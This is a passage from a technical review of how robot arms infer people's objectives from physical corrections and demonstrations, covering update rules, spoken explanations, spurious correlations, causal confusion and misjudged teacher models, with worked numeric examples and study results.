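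The robot can also use its uncertainty after the person has left. Suppose an accidental push has left the weight for tilt at 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The true weight could easily be −0.25, and then tilting the cup would be a mistake. Losey and O'Malley's cautious planner takes the best guess and the values one standard deviation above and below it, and plans for the least favourable of the three. This robot would keep the cup level. In the laptop example it would avoid the table, which is safe but may not be what the person wanted.

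However, the filter's new uncertainty does not depend on what the person did. The robot can therefore calculate how certain it will be after the next push before anyone touches it, and it uses this to choose informative scenes. A push that contradicts all the earlier ones makes the robot just as confident as one that agrees with them. If the waiter tilts the cup in every correction, the robot will become confident that tilting is right.

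Losey and O'Malley tested the filter only on simulated people, in 48 arrangements of the laptop, the table and the robot's starting position. These people corrected one point on the path at a time, wherever the error was largest. Losey and O'Malley compared the filter with the ordinary update rule, setting the rule's learning rate at each step to match the filter's average gain. The filter learned faster, even though the corrections did not have the kind of noise assumed in its design. The simulated people always moved the point towards where they wanted it, so the test showed that the filter works with incomplete corrections, but not whether it works with pushes in the wrong direction.

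### Several pushes with one purpose

People sometimes knowingly cause a side effect that they plan to fix with the next push. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, studied two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries between them towards the wrong side of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time, so pushing the first arm in the right direction squeezes or stretches the bag. Pushing the second arm then restores its shape.

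A robot that treats each push as a separate event learns from the first one that the shape of the bag doesn't matter, or even that the person wants to squeeze it. The second push may cancel this out, but the robot still hasn't learned that the person cares about the shape. Under the all-at-once rule, two pushes that change the bag's shape by −0.3 and +0.3 leave the weight roughly where it started.

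Li and colleagues instead give the whole sequence a score for each possible set of weights:

D = Σ δ^(K−i) R(ξ_i;θ) − γ Σ ‖a_i‖²

Here K is the number of pushes so far, a_i is the force of push i, and ξ_i is the path after that push. The constant δ reduces the influence of earlier paths, and γ sets the penalty for effort. The robot compares this score with the best score that a person with those weights could have achieved with the same number of pushes. Someone who didn't care about the bag could have skipped the second push, so that push suggests that the person did care.

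Finding the best sequence of pushes is slow because the program has to work out both when to push and how hard. Li and colleagues calculate the best sequence's score beforehand for a selection of weights, so the robot can update its estimate of the objective during the task.

Nine people each corrected the two arms in five rounds, and the robot had to identify their objective from three candidates. It was right 82% of the time when it considered the whole sequence of pushes, and 31% when it treated each push separately, about the same as guessing. When it used only the final path, it was right 53% of the time, because people who could move only one arm at a time never got the whole path right.

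In a simpler online task with 15 people and a single simulated robot, looking at the final path worked about as well as considering the sequence of pushes. The advantage of sequences may therefore be smaller when a waiter corrects one arm. Considering the sequence should still help if the waiter tilts the cup by accident, notices, and levels it, since someone who wanted the cup tilted would not have leveled it. If the waiter doesn't notice the tilt, the robot gets no second push to learn from.

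### Why people push, and when

All these methods assume that people push when the robot is doing something wrong and leave it alone when it isn't. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested this with 60 people. Each person supervised a robot arm as it tried 64 times to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and they could push the arm whenever they liked. Half had a competent robot, which would have succeeded in 75% of its attempts without help, and half had one that would have succeeded in 25%. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but its movements were planned in advance.

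| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |

The researchers had expected the opposite because they assumed people would trust a competent robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people expected more of the competent robot and stepped in at the first sign of trouble, but gave the incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

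An unnecessary push is a problem because the update rule assumes the person's path is better than the robot's. If the robot's weights were already right, any change makes them worse. Wang and colleagues are more worried about the failures people let pass, because a robot that treats silence as approval would learn that those failures were correct. They point out that an unnecessary correction at least shows the robot an acceptable way to do the task.

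They also checked the assumption behind the effort penalties in these models, that people trade effort against precision. People who pushed harder tended to place the shapes more precisely, but the relationship was weak. A robot therefore shouldn't take a forceful push as a sign that the person was being careful.

When a person steps in to correct a robot may itself be informative. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) found that adding this timing helped a program guess, early in a correction, where the person was taking the robot's hand. It did little to help the program learn more precisely what counted as a correct placement.

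Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, uses the movement both before and after the push. The method assumes that the person thought the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse until they stepped in, and that the corrected path is better than the one it replaced, but not necessarily the best possible. Wang tested this on 876 corrections from 120 people who had supervised a robot arm picking up and placing objects.

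Comparing the old and new paths point by point worked particularly well for inferring the person's goal. The movement before the push was better for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds at the best setting. A program that combined the two did both well, even with people whose corrections it had not seen in training.

But a robot that treats a correction only as better than the original path can still learn from accidental changes. A robot using Losey's all-at-once rule makes the same comparison and still learns to tilt the cup. If the robot compares the paths point by point, it infers that the person preferred the corrected path at each moment, including when the cup was tilted. Wang also did not use the learned preferences to control a robot, so it is unclear whether people would have had to correct it less often.

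### Explaining a push in words

The waiter could simply tell the robot what the push was for. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, describe a system that learns from a push and a spoken explanation together. A large language model receives the person's words, the changes in the features and a description of the scene. For each feature, it estimates whether the person was talking about it, how much its weight should change, and how confident it is in that estimate. The robot then changes the weight of feature i by

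(s_i ΔΦ_i + μ_i) / (s_i/v_i + 1)

ΔΦ_i is the change in the feature caused by the push, and μ_i is the change in weight suggested by the language model. s_i is large when that suggestion is uncertain. v_i is large when the person was talking about that feature and tiny when they weren't. If the suggestion is very uncertain, the formula becomes v_i × ΔΦ_i, which is Losey's update rule with v_i as the learning rate. If the suggestion has very little uncertainty, the robot mostly adopts it.

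Suppose the waiter says "keep it lower" while making the push that one-at-a-time learning failed on, which changes closeness by +0.2 and tilt by +0.3. For closeness, let v and s both be 0.5 and the suggested change be 0.3. Its weight rises by (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2. For tilt, which the waiter did not mention, let v be 0.005, s be 100 and the suggested change be 0. Its weight rises by only about 0.0015, even though the push changed tilt more than closeness.

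In a simulated task with a robot arm, the combined method reduced the error in the learned weights from 0.102, with pushes alone, to 0.044. Using the words only to select the relevant features reduced it to just 0.100. Most of the improvement came from the changes that the language model suggested. A version that used those suggestions but left the push out of the formula did just as well, although the language model still received the changes in the features.

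Real people were less clear than the simulated ones. Abi Nader and colleagues asked 15 non-experts to correct a simulated car with a steering wheel while speaking to it. Some gave instructions such as "move to the right lane", which did not correspond to any one feature. One person told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while accidentally steering towards it. In this study, the combined method learned the intended behaviour more accurately than pushes alone or words alone. Participants found it easier to understand than learning from pushes alone, but not significantly easier to use.

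The evidence for correcting a robot arm by hand is weaker. In the study with a real arm, 12 expert users steered it with a SpaceMouse, so they could not have twisted its wrist by gripping it badly. Recording the speech, transcribing it and running the language model also took roughly three to six seconds per correction. The tasks in Losey's first study lasted only 15 seconds, so the robot could have finished much of the movement before it had processed the explanation.

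Words can also change which features the robot considers in the first place. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system that uses spoken or written corrections to add missing features, broaden ones that are too specific and hide irrelevant ones. If the person near the laptop said that the table didn't matter, hiding the table feature would stop the robot from learning to avoid it. (When no known feature explains a push, Bobu and colleagues make the robot learn less from it, which a later section describes.)

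### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A person can also avoid accidentally changing the robot's movement by moving the objects around the robot instead of touching it. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) points out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Any of these could be the reason for the correction. In the paper's system, the robot repeats the same movement in a virtual scene while the person moves the objects until the movement is acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the laptop is the only possible reason for the correction.

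The researchers tested this with a cup standing next to the laptop, where the robot was supposed to avoid only the laptop. None of their models learned this from examples in which the robot moved. When the laptop moved instead, one model learned to avoid roughly the right area, while others avoided too much of the table or failed to connect the problem with the laptop. The researchers produced all the examples themselves and have not yet studied whether other people would find it natural to correct a scene instead of a robot. Moving objects around also can't teach the robot how level to hold a cup, since that depends on how the robot moves.

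*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) takes another approach, for robots that already have a policy. The robot uses people's corrections to find the main directions in which they tend to adjust its joints. It then tries adjustments in those directions and keeps the ones that earn more reward in the task, rather than copying the corrections. If the waiter twists the wrist in every correction, the robot may try twisting, but it will keep doing so only if the reward goes up. This only works if the robot can measure success without relying on the waiter's pushes, which is possible when the task is to insert a plug into a socket but harder when the waiter simply prefers the cup to travel close to the table.

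## What do teachers assume the robot already understands?

A waiter who shows a new colleague how to carry coffee doesn't explain that the coffee has to stay in the cup, or that tea works the same way, because the colleague already knows. The waiter leaves the same things unsaid when guiding a robot arm through the task, but the learning program has only the recording. The waiter may assume that the robot understands the movement's purpose, can work out cases nobody has shown it, knows which details are incidental, and is learning during the lesson. Any of these assumptions can be false even if the waiter handles the arm perfectly.

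### The goal and the path

If the gripper closes just beside the cup, a robot that copies recorded actions may carry on to the table with the gripper empty, whereas a new waiter would notice and reach again. This can happen because the gripper was holding the cup at that stage of every demonstration, and nothing in the training data identified delivering the coffee as the purpose of the movement.

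Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014), in *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, studied how people react when a robot takes the wrong thing from a demonstration. They asked 59 adults with almost no experience of robots to sit opposite a humanoid and show it eight everyday actions with their own hands. The manner mattered in four of the actions, such as wiping a window with a sponge, while only the end position mattered in the other four, such as hanging up a phone. The robot then either copied the object's path or moved the object straight to its end position. It responded to a given action the same way however often the person demonstrated it.

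People demonstrated an action 1.56 times on average when the robot copied the path, and 2.64 times when it went straight to the end. The average was highest, 2.99, when the manner mattered and the robot ignored it, so people evidently noticed that error. But they also tended to repeat actions like hanging up the phone when the robot took the straight route, even though it had achieved the goal. They seem to have taken a faithful copy as the better sign of understanding, perhaps partly because the experimenters had told them the robot would try to replicate their movements. A teacher who judges a robot this way could be satisfied with one that repeats the cup's path, and discover the problem only when the cup starts somewhere else.

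A demonstration may contain some evidence about whether the manner of the movement matters. Vollmer and colleagues found that people moved at 0.36 metres per second in actions where the manner mattered and 0.21 metres per second in the others. However, wiping a window may just be faster than hanging up a phone. This evidence would be harder to use in kinesthetic teaching, because the weight of a heavy arm also affects how fast people move it.

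### Cases nobody showed

A teacher can't demonstrate every case, so they have to judge how far the robot will generalise. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, offer a way to measure how well teachers do this. Let B be all the cases the robot should handle, such as every position on a tray from which it may have to pick a plant. Let b be the demonstrations, and R the cases the robot can handle after learning from them. Teaching efficacy is the share of the task that the robot has learned:

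ε = |R ∩ B| / |B|

Teaching efficiency divides this by the number of demonstrations:

η = ε / |b|

If eight demonstrations teach a robot to pick 80 of 100 plants, the teacher's efficacy is 80% and their efficiency is 10%. Anything the robot learns outside B, such as how to pick a plant just beyond the edge of the tray, doesn't affect either score.

These definitions separate three kinds of teaching failure. An unsuccessful demonstration is not an example of the task, perhaps because the teacher forgot which plant they had chosen and picked another. Efficacy then stays level or falls. Undemonstrated states are cases in B that the teacher never showed and the robot can't work out, because the teacher overestimated how far it would generalise. An ambiguous demonstration is so similar to earlier ones that efficacy hardly changes, which Sena and Howard attribute to teachers underestimating how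 much the robot has already learned. Other researchers usually call a demonstration ambiguous when it fits several objectives, not when it is redundant.

In Sena and Howard's first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics or machine learning taught a robot weighing less than a kilogram to move through a flat maze. They gripped the end of its arm and guided it from a 20 cm by 6 cm start zone, past two obstacles, to a target. The robot learned with a task-parameterised mixture model, and the researchers tested it from 140 starting points.

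Each person taught the robot in three conditions. In one, they got no feedback and had to guess when they had shown enough. In another, they saw a map after each demonstration, with the robot's successful paths in green and its failures in red. In the third, they had the map and also followed rules, such as starting the next demonstration close to a successful path in the area with the most failures.

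Median efficiency was 7.6% without feedback, 13.4% with the map and 14% with the map and rules. The paper describes the map's benefit as an improvement of about 180%, but the increase is 76%, since 13.4 is about 1.8 times 7.6. Adding the rules made no significant difference. Without feedback, people tended to give too few demonstrations, and only seven of the 30 did reasonably well. With the map, everyone came close to teaching the whole start zone. Sena and Howard do not report varying the order of the conditions, so practice may account for some of the gain.

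A map is less practical for a robot that works in three dimensions, so the teacher usually has to watch the robot perform instead. The second experiment tested which performances are worth watching. The teachers were 36 workers at a horticultural site, expert at sorting plants but with no background in robotics. They guided a seven-joint arm by hand in the plant-picking task described earlier, with a tray of 100 plants. Sena and Howard divided them into four groups of nine, and each person taught the task from scratch in three sessions of up to 15 minutes.

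| What the robot did during teaching | Mean efficiency | Efficiency, third session | Undemonstrated states | Ambiguous demonstrations | Wrong plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% | 11.4% | 499 | 54 | 4 |
| Repeated the plant just shown | 13.9% | 11.9% | 619 | 51 | 0 |
| Tried plants the teacher chose | 15.3% | 13.7% | 485 | 39 | 3 |
| Tried the four corners and the centre | 23.5% | 27.0% | 827 | 6 | 3 |

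People who watched the robot try the corners and the centre were about 1.7 times as efficient as the other groups. When the robot only repeated the plant they had just shown, people could notice a mistake, and nobody in that group picked the wrong plant. But a successful repeat gave them no evidence about the other 99 plants. People who chose their own tests did little better than those with no feedback, which suggests that novices don't know how to check whether a robot has generalised. Practice alone did not significantly improve efficiency across the groups over the three sessions.

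The efficiency scores make the corner-and-centre tests look better than they were. Each group produced 27 sets of demonstrations, one per person per session, so its robots had 2,700 plant positions to learn. The 827 undemonstrated states in the last row are about 31% of these, compared with 18% to 23% for the other groups, so the most efficient teachers left the largest part of the tray untaught. Teachers can score higher by stopping early, since one demonstration that covers 30 plants scores 30%, while seven that cover 90 plants score about 13%.

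Sena and Howard suggest that these teachers either stopped too soon or ran out of time. Five performances at about 25 seconds each took roughly two minutes after every demonstration. The tests clearly helped people avoid repeating themselves, but a grower who wants the robot to pick every plant would care more about efficacy, and this group probably did worst on that. (Novices can also take lessons in choosing what to show, as in *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025), which belongs to a later section.)

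### The mug and the lamp

More demonstrations don't help if they all share the same coincidence. Suppose a left-handed person teaches a robot where to put a mug on a desk. The mug goes on the left in every demonstration, and a lamp always stands there too. The robot has two features of the mug's position to consider, being on the left and being near the lamp.

One possible objective gives a weight of 2 to the mug being on the left, and another gives a weight of 2 to it being near the lamp. The table shows how each would score the two places where the mug could go.

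| Position of the lamp | Position of the mug | Score if the left matters | Score if the lamp matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 2 | 2 |
| Left | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Left | 2 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 2 |

While the lamp stands on the left, both objectives give identical scores. With the noisily optimal teacher and β = 1, each predicts an 88% probability that the person will put the mug on the left. If the robot initially assigns the two objectives equal probability, it will still do so after a hundred such demonstrations. An objective with a weight of 1 on each feature fits just as well.

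If someone moves the lamp to the right and the teacher still puts the mug on the left, the robot's probability for the correct objective rises from 50% to 88%, because this demonstration has a probability of 88% if the left matters and 12% if the lamp does. A second demonstration with the lamp on the right raises the robot's probability to 98%.

Programs that copy movement have the same problem. If someone moves the lamp, a mixture model could place the mug partway between its usual spot and the lamp, as with the coaster that the teacher hardly moved. A cloned policy might follow either the usual spot or the lamp.

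The teacher has no particular reason to move the lamp, because it's obvious to them that the lamp doesn't matter. Each demonstration is correct, so checking them one by one wouldn't reveal the problem. Ngui and colleagues ran into the same problem with their cup and laptop.

Even a partial coincidence can cause failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes a robot that learned to take a book off a shelf by pulling it out horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. The training set contained equal numbers of both movements, but the horizontal pull appeared more often with a white background. In tests with a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, which then fell. It succeeded in only 44% of these tests. After the researchers identified the demonstrations that caused the problem and rebalanced the training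 set, success rose to 84%.

Camera viewpoint and lighting can mislead a policy in the same way, according to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026). Someone teaching a robot at home in a single afternoon would probably keep both the same throughout.

### When an effect looks like a cause

A learning program can also learn to act on a result of the teacher's action instead of the reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so nothing prompts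 the network to brake for a pedestrian. A network trained without the view of the dashboard has to rely on the road and drives better.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced this effect in several simulated control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to a network's input. The network then needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as one without that input, or never performed as well. In Pong, it predicted the recorded actions better but played worse. They also cite another group's driving experiment, in which a network given the car's past path matched the recordings better but had nearly twice as many collisions as one that wasn't.

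Recordings of a guided arm contain similar shortcuts. The hand usually keeps moving in the same direction, so a network given the hand's last few positions can predict most next actions without using any information about the cup. The earlier policies that learned to stay still from a teacher's opening pause may be a related case. But information about the past can also help, since Mandlekar and colleagues' policies with a short memory did better than those without one.

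De Haan and colleagues propose training a network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then finding out which subset works. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets. To find the right one, they either run some of the resulting policies and compare their rewards, or ask the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree. In the mug example, someone similarly has to move the lamp and see where the teacher puts the mug.

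Researchers still haven't found a general, low-effort solution. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that each known case has needed its own fix, apart from the labor-intensive option of repeatedly asking an expert while the robot works. Some researchers blame drift away from the demonstrations rather than confusion about causes. The paper also describes a case in which a network could fit its training data exactly by copying one of its inputs. More data would not remove this shortcut, no matter how much was added.

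### Saying what matters

Instead of moving the lamp, the teacher could tell the robot that it doesn't matter. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, describe a system that learns objectives from demonstrations paired with instructions. The state of the scene is a list of 19 numbers, which give the position and rotation of the robot's hand and the positions of a person, a laptop and a table. A large language model reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. During training, the program adds a penalty for each state:

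L = Σ (1 − m_j) |r(s^(j)) − r(s)|

Here r is the learned reward, s is the state, and s^(j) is the same state with random noise added to its jth number. The mark m_j is 1 if that number is relevant and 0 if it isn't. The penalty grows when noise in an irrelevant number changes the reward. If the state included the lamp's position and the teacher said "put it on the left", the program would penalise any reward that depended on the lamp's position.

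In simulation, a system that received the same instructions but didn't use these marks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do about as well. Simply deleting the numbers marked irrelevant worked poorly when the language model made the marks, because its mistakes removed information the robot needed.

Real instructions can be as incomplete as demonstrations. If a person says only "stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and guesses what the person was avoiding. The correct reading was among its guesses 76% of the time. This comparison would not resolve the mug example if the person said only "keep it close", because the demonstrations bring the mug close to both the left edge and the lamp. Hwang and colleagues also tested the system on a real arm, but two experts gave all 1,200 demonstrations, so it is unclear how well the system works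 with untrained teachers.

Language can also help with cases the teacher assumes are covered. Someone who tells a robot to keep coffee away from a laptop probably expects it to avoid a phone too. The system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* can broaden a laptop feature to cover all electronics. In a simulated test that required only this kind of broadening, it scored 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, while a method that could only add features scored 0.59.

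Twelve people, five of them new to robots, typed corrections for a simulated arm and rated the system better at understanding their intent than two alternatives. But the system relies on the language model's common sense, which its designers say fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. Wanting every mug on the left could be one of these.

Teachers may not know what they need to say, because a robot's behaviour doesn't clearly show what it has learned incorrectly. Merker and colleagues tested this with 12 people, moderately experienced with robots, who guided a real robot arm as it carried a mug. Before people gave new demonstrations, the robot either offered no guidance, performed the task using what it had learned so far, or named the feature it was uncertain about, such as distance to the laptop. After watching the robot perform the task, people often misidentified the feature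 that needed attention.

When the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations improved its behaviour by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other two conditions, behaviour got worse by 0.018 and 0.016. Much of the difference arose because the program gave extra weight to the feature the robot had named. When Merker and colleagues applied this weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature is still useful, because it justifies assuming that the teacher was paying attention to that feature.

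### Teaching a robot that isn't learning

When people teach other people, they usually see the learner change during the lesson. In much of kinesthetic teaching, the robot only records, and an engineer trains the policy afterwards. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) compares when robots learn with when their teachers would think they do. The comparison covers 20 of 195 papers from a review's reference list, selected because people in them interacted with a robot and could influence what it did.

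Dallas and colleagues classified each study twice on a scale with four main levels, once by what the robot's program did and once by what the teacher could see of it. At the lowest level, the robot never learns from the interaction. At the second, it learns once, after the teaching has finished. At the third, it learns several times during the session, for example after each part of a task, and at the highest it learns continuously. Some robots combine levels.

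The two classifications differed most for robots that didn't learn at all. Scripted movements, gaze and quick responses made some of these robots look as if they were adapting. People then exaggerated their actions, changed their timing and altered their demonstrations, but none of this affected what the robots did later. The experiment by Vollmer and colleagues came closest of any study to purely continuous learning, but its robot only appeared to learn that way.

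Vollmer's robot followed the object with its gaze for some people, looked in random directions for others, and stared at a fixed point for the rest. When the gaze followed the object, people moved it at 0.24 metres per second and took 9.0 seconds, compared with 0.32 metres per second and 6.7 seconds when the gaze was fixed. When the gaze was random, people took 8.9 seconds, and their speed did not differ significantly from that of people whose robot followed the object. People may therefore slow down for a robot that merely seems responsive, even if its gaze reveals nothing about what it has understood.

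People also reacted to the robot's failures. They tended to simplify their next demonstration after it reproduced an action incorrectly, and to emphasise the important parts when it got the action partly right. These are sensible ways to help a learner that remembers the previous attempt. But if the robot only stores the recordings for later training, the program receives plain, simplified and exaggerated versions of the same action together. It may then infer from their differences that a part the teacher emphasised only once can vary freely.

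Dallas and colleagues found that people also tended to give redundant or overly cautious demonstrations when the robot learned only after the session and so showed no sign of learning during it. In one study, a robot changed its position between demonstrations, which made it look as if it was learning as it went. People who taught this robot attached more importance to variety than those who taught a stationary one, and their demonstrations led to better performance. A false belief about when the robot learns can therefore improve teaching if it prompts people to show something new.

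These patterns are tentative because Dallas and colleagues drew all 20 papers from one reference list and had only a handful at each level. They also inferred what teachers would have perceived from how each study presented the robot's learning, rather than asking the teachers. Even so, the effort people put into teaching is a poor guide to whether a robot is learning. The students in Waterloo kept improving over five sessions with Pepper, even though it learned nothing from any of them.

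## What happens when the robot misjudges its teacher?

To infer a teacher's objective, a robot's program needs assumptions about which other movements the person could have made, which features they might care about, and how closely their behaviour follows their wishes. If a waiter tilts a cup because the robot's arm is too stiff to level, a program with the wrong assumptions may infer that the waiter wants the cup tilted.

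### Movements the teacher couldn't make

The noisily optimal teacher formula compares the movement a person showed with all the others in the choice set. Suppose the arm could carry the cup along three paths, and two possible objectives score them as follows.

| | Path A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Objective 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The teacher shows path B. The robot starts with equal probabilities for the two objectives and uses β = 1. If the teacher could have shown any of the three paths, the formula gives B a probability of 0.24 under objective 1, where A is the best path, and 0.58 under objective 2. The robot's probability for objective 2 therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.70.

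But suppose the teacher couldn't manage path A, perhaps because it meant lifting the elbow while holding the gripper level. With only B and C left, both objectives give B a probability of 0.73, because each scores it one point higher than C. The demonstration therefore teaches the robot nothing, and the probability of objective 2 stays at 0.50. A robot that wrongly counts A as possible will still raise that probability to 0.70, and to about 0.99 after five demonstrations of B.

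Inverse reinforcement learning usually misjudges the teacher by counting every path the arm can follow as one the teacher could have shown. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) compared several kinds of error in this set of possible demonstrations, called the choice set, and found that some can be catastrophic. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, argue that since robots will inevitably get the choice set wrong, they should err towards underestimating what the teacher can do.

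In their example, a person steering an arm with a joystick can't help spilling at least 75% of the coffee. Suppose a path can spill 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and the robot is considering two objectives, one that gives a point for a full spill and one that takes a point away. With β = 1 and all five paths in the choice set, a demonstration that spills 75% gives the pro-spilling objective a probability of 0.62. If the choice set contains only the 75% and 100% paths, that probability falls to 0.44, so the robot leans towards keeping the cup upright even though nobody has demonstrated it.

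Jonnavittula and Losey also work out the extreme cases for a teacher who always shows the best movement they can. A robot that overestimates this teacher can become certain of the wrong objective, while one that underestimates them will, at worst, learn nothing. It isn't practical for the robot to wait for people to reveal their limits, because they are trying to show good movements. If someone can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and β is 5, there is at most a 29% chance that they will flip it even once in 50 demonstrations.

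Their program therefore builds the choice set from the demonstrations. It adds paths with small random deformations, paths that take fewer joystick commands, and paths that hold the commands steadier. The person could probably have made any of these movements.

The researchers first tested this on simulated people with built-in limits, such as a driver who had to get three race cars round obstacles but could steer only one at a time. Robots that treated every movement as possible for the person were overconfident. The new method was more cautious and better at recovering what the person wanted. Ten students then used a joystick to teach a seven-joint arm three tasks that the researchers had made impossible to demonstrate properly. In one, moving the arm across the table automatically tilted a coffee cup. The new method estimated the students' objectives more accurately than a program that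 treated every movement as possible, and the students rated it significantly higher.

Because the researchers had created the limits, the assumption that people were doing their best was bound to be right. Outside the laboratory, a robot using this method might straighten a cup that someone had tilted on purpose. The method also uses joystick commands to determine which paths are simpler. For a hand-guided arm, an engineer would have to define simplicity differently, perhaps by which paths a person could manage with one hand.

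### Reasons the robot has no feature for

Sometimes the teacher makes the right movement, but the robot has no feature for the reason behind it. Bobu and colleagues address this by having the robot estimate β along with the weights, instead of fixing β beforehand. If no set of weights makes the movement look sensible, the robot estimates a low β for all of them and learns little.

Suppose the teacher in the three-path example shows C to keep the cup away from a candle, and the robot has no feature for candles. No path scores lower than C under either objective. With β fixed at 1, the robot's probability for objective 2 rises to 0.70 only because C is a smaller mistake under that objective. If the robot instead starts with equal probabilities for β = 1 and β = 0 (a teacher who moves at random), seeing C raises its probability for β = 0 to 0.69 and its probability for objective 2 to only 0.56.

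Doubling every weight has the same effect on the formula as doubling β, so Bobu and colleagues fix the overall size of the weights. Their program compares 19 sets of weights at nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.

In a test of the method, 12 people guided a seven-joint arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people were supposed to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with high confidence. When they were supposed to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, β was low for every set of weights.

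The method was less successful when the person guiding the arm started in a different position. Some people who steered the cup away from themselves also kept it clear of the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop mattered. It also had trouble when people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The table feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every moment, so the best path dropped straight down and then followed the surface. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which is more natural. The robot therefore treated each of these demonstrations as noisy, and it identified the right weights only after combining all 12.

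During a physical correction there isn't time to compare so many combinations, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut based on wasted effort. The robot works out the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, then estimates

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

u is the actual push, u\* is the gentlest one, k is the number of values needed to describe a push, and λ sets how much people mind the effort. If someone presses the arm straight down and the robot has a feature for height, u is close to u\* and β̂ is high. If they twist the wrist to level the cup, a much gentler push could have produced the same slight change in height, so β̂ is low. For a push of strength 5, β̂ is about 24 times higher when the gentlest alternative has strength 4.9 than when it has strength 1.

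To interpret β̂, the researchers told people what to correct and recorded their pushes. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). The robot uses these data to judge how likely a feature is to explain a new push, and scales down the ordinary correction update accordingly. If the full update would add 0.2 to a weight and the scaling factor is 0.1, the weight rises by only 0.02. The robot makes a separate estimate for each feature because people often change more than one by accident.

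In the main study, 12 people corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. Ten of them had technical backgrounds. The robot had a feature for the problem in only half of the tasks. The table compares the version that estimated β with one that kept β fixed.

| Measure | Robot had the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the robot's path and the desired one | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Smaller with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
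| How much the weights wandered during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Less with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

When the robot estimated β, participants also reported fewer signs of unintended learning, such as having to undo their own corrections. But they did not rate the robot as significantly better at understanding or completing the task. A robot that has no feature for the cup's angle can avoid learning something false from a twist of the wrist, but it still can't learn to hold the cup level.

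Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low β doesn't show whether the robot is missing a feature or has a wrong model of how people behave. The robot may be unable to tell a waiter who can't level the arm from one who is avoiding a candle. The researchers suggest that a robot working alongside someone could stop and ask. Giving the robot a richer set of features makes these problems harder to detect, because some wrong objective is then more likely to fit whatever the person did.

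### Unreliable teachers and biased ones

A robot that is wrong only about β may still learn the right objective. A teacher with weights (4, 2) and β = 2 behaves exactly like one with weights (8, 4) and β = 1. If the robot wrongly assumes that the first teacher has β = 1, it will infer weights of (8, 4), which are twice the true weights but rank every path in the same order. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, state this as a general result for noisily optimal behaviour. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, provided that the program allows the rescaled weights.

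This reassurance applies when the robot has seen enough demonstrations to know how often the teacher makes each choice. With only one or two, too high a β can still make the robot certain too soon. The result also doesn't cover a teacher who is more reliable about some features than others, as in Merker and colleagues' model. Suppose a waiter gives a weight of 4 to keeping the cup level and 2 to keeping it low, but is half as reliable about keeping it low. A robot that assumes a single β will infer weights in the ratio 4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, and so may rank paths differently from the waiter.

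Biases can do more damage than noise, because they push behaviour in a consistent direction. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person in a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. The person can see only a few steps ahead, so they head for the bottom reward without noticing the top one. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. In simulations, the robot's inferences were far worse when it wrongly assumed the person was noisily optimal than when it knew about their irrationalities. Someone guiding a robot arm could be similarly short-sighted, choosing a comfortable posture that soon leads to a joint limit.

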